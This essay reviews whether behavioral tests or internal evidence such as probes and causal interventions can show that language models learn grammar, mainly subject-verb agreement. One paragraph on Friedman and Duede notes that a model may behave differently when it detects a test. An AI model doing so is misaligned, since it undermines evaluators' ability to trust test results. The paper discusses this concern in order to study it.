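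The evidence from removing units still depends on behavior, because the effect was measured as a drop in accuracy on BLiMP. If a model used one of the simple rules that Vázquez Martínez and colleagues wrote for BLiMP's sets, removing the units that carry out that rule would lower accuracy, just as removing units for a grammatical rule would. Log odds ratios have the same limitation, since they measure a shift from one expected word to another. An intervention can show that part of a model causes a preference, but researchers still need well-chosen sentences to tell whether the preference reflects grammar.

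### Agreement as a test for new methods

Researchers still use subject-verb agreement to test methods for finding circuits. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the method in *Beyond Patching* on twelve tasks, including three versions of agreement. One reason to use agreement is that changing "key" to "keys" gives a clean contrast with a known effect on the verb. Such contrasts are harder to construct for most other model behaviors.

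The choice of contrast also affects the result. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that different ways of altering a sentence can produce different circuits for the same task. Their method finds circuits without contrasting sentences. It compares how several paraphrases of a sentence would each change the model's weights in training, assuming that whatever the paraphrases have in common belongs to the task. In GPT-2, the method ranked attention heads about as well as patching-based methods did. However, the team measured this by patching activity between contrasting sentences, so the evaluation relied on the kind of contrast the method was meant to avoid.

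The method also identified two units in GPT-2 as specialized for agreement. When the team kept only the part of the hidden state associated with these units, the model's preference for the right verb rose on all three agreement tasks. Its preference for the right answer rose even more on two gender tasks, one of which involves choosing a pronoun. The scores may not be comparable between tasks, but the effects on gender were statistically clear. A pronoun also has to match an earlier noun, so the two units may help match words in general, not only subjects and verbs.

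## Which questions behavior can settle

Researchers who disagree about the value of behavioral evidence are often defending different claims. They can directly measure what a model outputs, but only in the conditions they test. Behavior can also refute the claim that no system could learn a certain rule from text alone. Behavior alone can't establish that a model represents the rule or that it processes sentences as people do. Researchers disagree most sharply about representation, with some treating tests of output as the standard and others putting more trust in causal interventions.

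### What a model will output

A researcher can find out how often a model will write "the keys to the cabinet is" without knowing the mechanism behind it. They can generate text with the model or add up the relevant probabilities, as Newman and colleagues did with their model-weighted score.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, extend this approach to larger questions, including whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, and when people can trust a model. In their view, scientists can address many such questions by observing what the whole system does in varied contexts, without first deciding whether it has mental states. They suggest varying the model's training and standing instructions, the prompt, the tools it can use and how much of the earlier conversation it can draw on. Some of these matter for grammar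 too, since agreement scores in Chen and Jumelet's comparison changed with assistant training and when a short statement came before the test sentence.

No one can test every context, so researchers need a way to predict behavior they haven't observed. Internal evidence can help, as when Lakretz and colleagues used an LSTM's number units to predict its errors on nested sentences. They still had to test the model on those sentences to find out whether the prediction was right.

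A further problem for safety testing is that a model may behave differently if it detects a test. Its good behavior there is then weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere. Friedman and Duede ask how to design behavioral tests that allow for this. Scoring sentence probabilities is less exposed to the problem. The researcher supplies both sentences and reads off the kind of numbers the model uses to generate text, so the model does not choose how to act. Detecting the test could distort the result only if it changed the relative probabilities of "are" and "is".

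### Whether a rule can be learned from text

Behavioral evidence is strongest in arguments about learning. If someone claims that no learner could acquire a rule from text without innate knowledge of grammar, a network that learns the rule without such knowledge is a counterexample. Researchers don't need to know how the network applies the rule, but they need test sentences for which simpler rules give the wrong answer.

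Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, call such a result a how-possibly explanation, which shows how something could happen, whereas a how-actually explanation identifies the mechanism that produces it. They compare language models to the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of pieces move around a grid until a certain share of their neighbors, such as a third, are of their own kind. Even this mild preference separates the two kinds. The model weakened the belief that segregation must result from strong prejudice, although it did not show why any real city is segregated. Similarly, a language model could show that innate grammar is unnecessary for learning a rule without showing whether children rely on it.

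The results so far are mixed. Suzuki and Sugawara cite a 2025 study by Ziv and others in which many models did poorly on several complex constructions and often learned patterns found in no known language more readily than natural ones. In another 2025 study, Johnsen used some of the same material to test models with assistant training and found that their judgments generally reflected hierarchical structure. One model's success is enough to refute a claim of impossibility, however many other models fail, but only if the claim covers the kind and amount of text that the successful model received.

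The strongest denial that such results matter to linguistics is *Large language models are not about natural language* (Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues, 2025), a reply to Futrell and Mahowald's *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (2026, online in 2025). Bolhuis and colleagues call the models "useless for linguistics" because they are probabilistic, need vast amounts of data and analyze strings of words. In their view, human language depends on a system in the mind that generates hierarchical structures of thought.

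The point about data is a good objection to arguments from the largest models, since a child never receives trillions of words. It is a weaker objection to arguments from small models trained on 100 million words or fewer. Suzuki and Sugawara report that some of these small models matched much larger ones on tests of grammar, but many of the best went through the same text hundreds or thousands of times. Whether that counts as learning from a child's data depends on whether the claim is about the number of different sentences or the total exposure.

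The objection to probabilities is weaker. In their response, Futrell and Mahowald point out that a system can be both probabilistic and hierarchical. A probabilistic context-free grammar, for example, builds phrases from smaller phrases using rules that each have a probability. They add that children also learn from a stream of sound, without anyone marking the phrases.

Researchers can also change the learner and observe the effect on its behavior. *Not-So-Strange Love* (McCoy, 2026) describes an experiment that biased a network toward one linguistic theory of syllables by first training it on many artificial languages that fit the theory. The network could then learn a new syllable pattern from 100 examples, whereas standard networks needed 20,000. It could even learn languages that the theory rules out, but it needed far more examples to do so.

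This is direct evidence of what a bias contributes to a network's learning, but not of whether children have that bias. According to *A promise of LLMs*, another of the commentaries, language models often lack children's tendency to make irregular patterns regular, and they seem to prefer languages with natural properties less strongly than people do.

### Whether the model represents the rule

The best-known argument that behavior can't settle what goes on inside a system comes from the philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, which defends the doctrine that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the internal processing behind it. Block imagined a machine whose makers have listed every possible conversation of a certain length, such as an hour, in which the machine's side sounds like an ordinary person. After each remark, the machine finds a listed conversation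 that starts with everything said so far and outputs the next line. It would respond as sensibly as a person to any remark, but only by looking up entries.

A grammatical version of this machine would store the correct verb form for every beginning of a sentence. No real model works this way, because there are too many beginnings to store. With 1,000 nouns, each in the singular and plural, there are 2,000 × 2,000, or 4 million, beginnings like "The keys near the cabinet". Adding a phrase such as "behind the door" makes 8 billion, and one more phrase makes 16 trillion, which is 16,000 times the number of parameters in Pythia-1b. The training text could not supply the entries either. Gulordava and colleagues' LSTMs learned from about 80 million words and usually chose the right form in nonsense sentences that were not in that text.

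Success on new sentences therefore rules out a table of whole sentences, but not smaller tables. A list of 2,000 noun forms marked singular or plural, combined with the rule "agree with the first noun", gives the right verb for all 16 trillion beginnings.

The size of the table does not refute Block either, because his argument requires only that such a machine could exist in principle. On his view, two systems could behave identically in every situation and still use different processes. More test sentences can bring researchers closer to knowing all of a model's behavior, but even complete knowledge of it would not show which process the model uses. Whether this matters depends on what it means to know a rule. A sufficiently large table would know the agreement rule if that means reliably preferring the right form, but not if it means working out which noun is the subject. No list of the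 table's answers could show whether it works out the subject.

Futrell and Mahowald take a position between these two, based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of "real patterns". People believe the moon is not made of cheese even if they have never thought about it. Probably nothing in their heads consistently corresponds to this belief, but attributing it to them still helps predict what they will say or do. Futrell and Mahowald think the structures linguists describe may be real in the same sense, in people and in models. A model could then follow a rule of grammar even if no single part of it stores that rule.

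They nonetheless give more weight to internal evidence on whether models represent hierarchical structure. Behavioral tests support the conclusion that models do, they write, but "more importantly" so do probing and causal interventions, because these begin to answer why a model produces its output. For example, Ravfogel and colleagues changed the clause structure that BERT encoded while leaving the words alone. Comparing probabilities for ordinary sentences could not have separated clause structure from wording.

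Futrell and Mahowald also warn that a method with too much freedom can find structure that isn't there. They don't expect to find a circuit in a large network or a brain that carries out a grammatical rule exactly, and they say researchers may have to accept "shades of gray".

Agarwal and colleagues found that syntax probes did not predict models' choices on BLiMP, and they call external tests "the gold standard". The best argument for their view is that knowledge of grammar should make some difference to what a model does. If a probe finds clear sentence trees in one model and poor ones in another, but both choose grammatical sentences equally well, the trees may have little to do with the choice. This is a strong argument against treating a probe's score as a measure of knowledge, but a weaker one against causal interventions, which include a behavioral test because they measure how an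 internal change affects the output.

Friedman and Duede argue that internal findings mean little until researchers know how the system behaves in many contexts. They rely on a 2017 article by the neuroscientist John Krakauer and others, who criticized their own field for concentrating on circuits at the expense of behavior. Krakauer and colleagues doubted that anyone would discover flight by studying a single ostrich feather. In their view, researchers have to start with how birds flap their wings to fly, and can then ask what feathers contribute.

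Their more detailed example is a fish that finds objects in the dark with a weak electric field. When two such fish meet, each adjusts its field to avoid jamming the other's. Scientists had worked out this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. They realized only after observing the fish catch prey that signals covering the whole body come mainly from other fish, while prey affects a small area. They then tried local signals and discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

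According to Friedman and Duede, one internal pattern in a language model can fit several descriptions. A probe may seem to detect which statements a model believes, when the model only accepts them for some practical purpose. Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by changing what is at stake, because acceptance varies with the situation and belief shouldn't. Agreement raises a similar problem. A probe that outputs "plural" after "The keys to the cabinet" could be detecting the number of the subject or of the first noun, which are the same here but can differ in other sentences. The three attention heads that Kumon and Yanaka studied looked like a mechanism for filler-gap dependencies until amplifying them also improved accuracy on agreement.

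These examples are better evidence for testing varied contexts than for giving behavior priority. Researchers can also run a probe or an intervention on sentences where the first noun is not the subject, and Friedman and Duede acknowledge that internal methods may produce important results. Behavioral tests provide the facts to be explained. If researchers had not known that models prefer "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", they would not have looked for units that carry number past "cabinet".

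*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews work on syntax in transformer language models up to July 2025. It covers 337 articles with 1,015 results for individual models.

| What Graichen and colleagues counted | Share or number |
|---|---|
| Results that concern BERT | 30% |
| Results that concern BERT or its variants | 58% |
| Articles on models that use words on both sides, like BERT | 59% |
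| Articles on models that predict from earlier words, like GPT-2 | 28% |
| Articles on both types of model | 13% |
| Articles that tested only English | 69% |
| Articles on a single category of grammatical phenomenon | 62% |
| Articles that used a benchmark | 42, with BLiMP used 29 times |

More than 50 articles covered each of several topics, including agreement, word order, parts of speech and the links between words. Far fewer covered phenomena that also involve meaning, such as reflexives, negation and filler-gap dependencies. Over the years, behavioral tests, probing and mechanistic studies have each made up a fairly similar share of the articles, though probing has declined. Probing studies of BERT-like models fell from 24 in 2022 to 9 in 2023, after an influential critique of the method. The mechanistic category includes any study of a model's internal dynamics, even one that also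 used probes or behavioral tests.

Graichen and colleagues recommend moving decisively toward causal methods that connect behavior with internal processes. They reason that a probe can't show that a model uses what the probe finds, and that a high test score doesn't necessarily reflect underlying competence. However, their own attempt to summarize what models know shows a practical advantage of behavioral tests. They had planned to use the whole database, but the studies differed too much in concepts and methods, so they used only BLiMP scores, from 25 articles.

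The average score was 72% across models of very different sizes. The median was above 85% for each of the three types of agreement and below 75% for islands, quantifiers and several other phenomena. Researchers can compare such scores across dozens of models because everyone used the same sentences and measure. Causal studies don't yet have a shared benchmark on this scale, so more of them would not necessarily make the overall picture clearer.

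### Whether the model works as people do

A model could represent the agreement rule and still apply it differently from a person. To separate claims about which rule a model represents from claims about how it applies that rule, several participants in the debate use a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr's 1982 book *Vision*. Marr held that one can explain an information-processing system at three levels.

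| Level | What it explains | Example from agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What the system computes, and why | The verb form that matches the subject |
| Algorithmic | The representations and steps it uses | Storing the subject's number until the verb, or copying it there by attention |
| Implementational | The physical parts that carry out the steps | Computer chips or brain cells |

In *Are Language Models Models?*, Resnik (2026) uses the Fibonacci sequence to show that different algorithms can carry out the same computation. The sequence begins 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, and each later number is the sum of the two before it. A program that starts with the first two numbers and keeps adding the last two reaches the 20th number, 6,765, after 18 additions. Another program can find the 20th number by first finding the 19th and 18th, finding each of those in the same way, and so on. If it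 never stores a result for reuse, it needs 6,764 additions to get the same answer.

Outputs alone can't distinguish these programs, but their running times could. Psychologists use reading times for a similar purpose, so behavior can be evidence about algorithms if it includes timing. This is harder with a transformer, which uses the same layers for every word, easy or difficult, so researchers use surprisal instead.

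Suzuki and Sugawara attribute to Ambridge and Blything the view that a theory need only predict human behavior well. Ambridge and Blything argued in 2024 that language models are better theories than traditional ones because they better predict people's judgments about which verbs fit which sentence patterns. The best argument for this view is that linguists have always tested theories against such judgments. If language is as complex as a financial market, the most accurate account of it may also be hard for anyone to understand. Suzuki and Sugawara reply that a model's success at prediction shows one possible way to produce the behavior, and that people may produce it differently.

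Resnik denies that language models are good models of human language at any of Marr's levels. The models clearly don't resemble the brain physically. At the computational level, Resnik objects that researchers would still have to connect even a good match in behavior to a biologically plausible process.

Resnik's main argument is that systems can behave alike while using different algorithms. Suppose two aliens arrive on Earth, read nearly everything ever written and become wonderful conversationalists. Scientists could examine their brains but would have no reason to expect them to work like ours. Similarly, sharks and dolphins both catch prey in the sea, but sharks detect electric fields and dolphins use echoes. Medical researchers choose ferrets to study influenza because they already know that ferret lungs resemble human ones. Resnik sees no comparable evidence for language models and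 recommends using them as tools, for example to estimate how predictable a word is.

Futrell and Mahowald expect more similarity, because systems that solve the same hard problem may be driven toward similar solutions. In vision, for example, networks trained to recognize objects strikingly resemble the visual system. Resnik replies that language consists of very different subproblems, while Futrell and Mahowald think people handle these together more than psychologists used to believe. They also argue that dolphin scientists would learn a great deal from sharks whose brains they could examine, at the very least which of their assumptions about catching prey were unnecessary. That is a good reason to study language models, but it doesn't justify inferring a human mechanism from a model's behavior, which is the inference Resnik objects to.

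In *Across the Levels of Analysis*, Nair and Phillips (2026) raise a similar objection about reading. In the 1960s, psychologists tried to explain how difficult a whole sentence was by the number of grammatical transformations needed to derive it. The theory became a cautionary tale, though some of its findings lasted. Nair and Phillips see surprisal theory as a revival of this approach with much better measurements, because it again relates a general measure of difficulty to a general measure of complexity.

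They accept that unlikely words are harder to process and that language models give good estimates of word probability across languages and large datasets. They object that these probabilities describe which words are difficult, but psychologists also want to know which mental steps make them difficult. In a language model, the effects of predictability come entirely from probabilities, but in people they may also have other sources.

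Behavioral tests can count against the claim that a language model explains how people process sentences. Suzuki and Sugawara cite a 2024 study by Huang and others in which language models' surprisal systematically underestimated how hard people find sentences with a temporary ambiguity, such as garden path sentences. Nair and Phillips add that model probabilities don't adequately capture how people respond when a sentence reverses who did what to whom. A model whose probabilities fail to predict human difficulty is at best an incomplete account of human processing. A good fit would be weaker evidence for the claim, since another process could predict the same reading times.

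Looking inside the model is not enough to show that it works as people do, because the comparison also needs evidence about people. The comparison is harder still because, as McCoy points out, the network trained on syllables is graded at Marr's algorithmic level but can still follow a theory with strict categories at his computational level. Graded activity in a model or a brain therefore does not prove that it lacks a strict rule.

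Suzuki and Sugawara would require that a model predict human behavior broadly and that its internal activity match a person's brain activity about as closely as one person's brain activity matches another's. They accept that a network for object recognition has met this standard, because its successive layers correspond to known stages of the visual system.

Schrimpf and others found in 2021 that transformers' internal activity predicted a substantial part of people's brain responses to sentences, and that even untrained transformers had some success. Feghhi and others reanalyzed the same brain scans in 2024 and attributed much of this success to simple properties such as sentence length and word position. Neuroscientists also disagree about where the basic language areas begin and end, so there is no established standard yet for what counts as a match.
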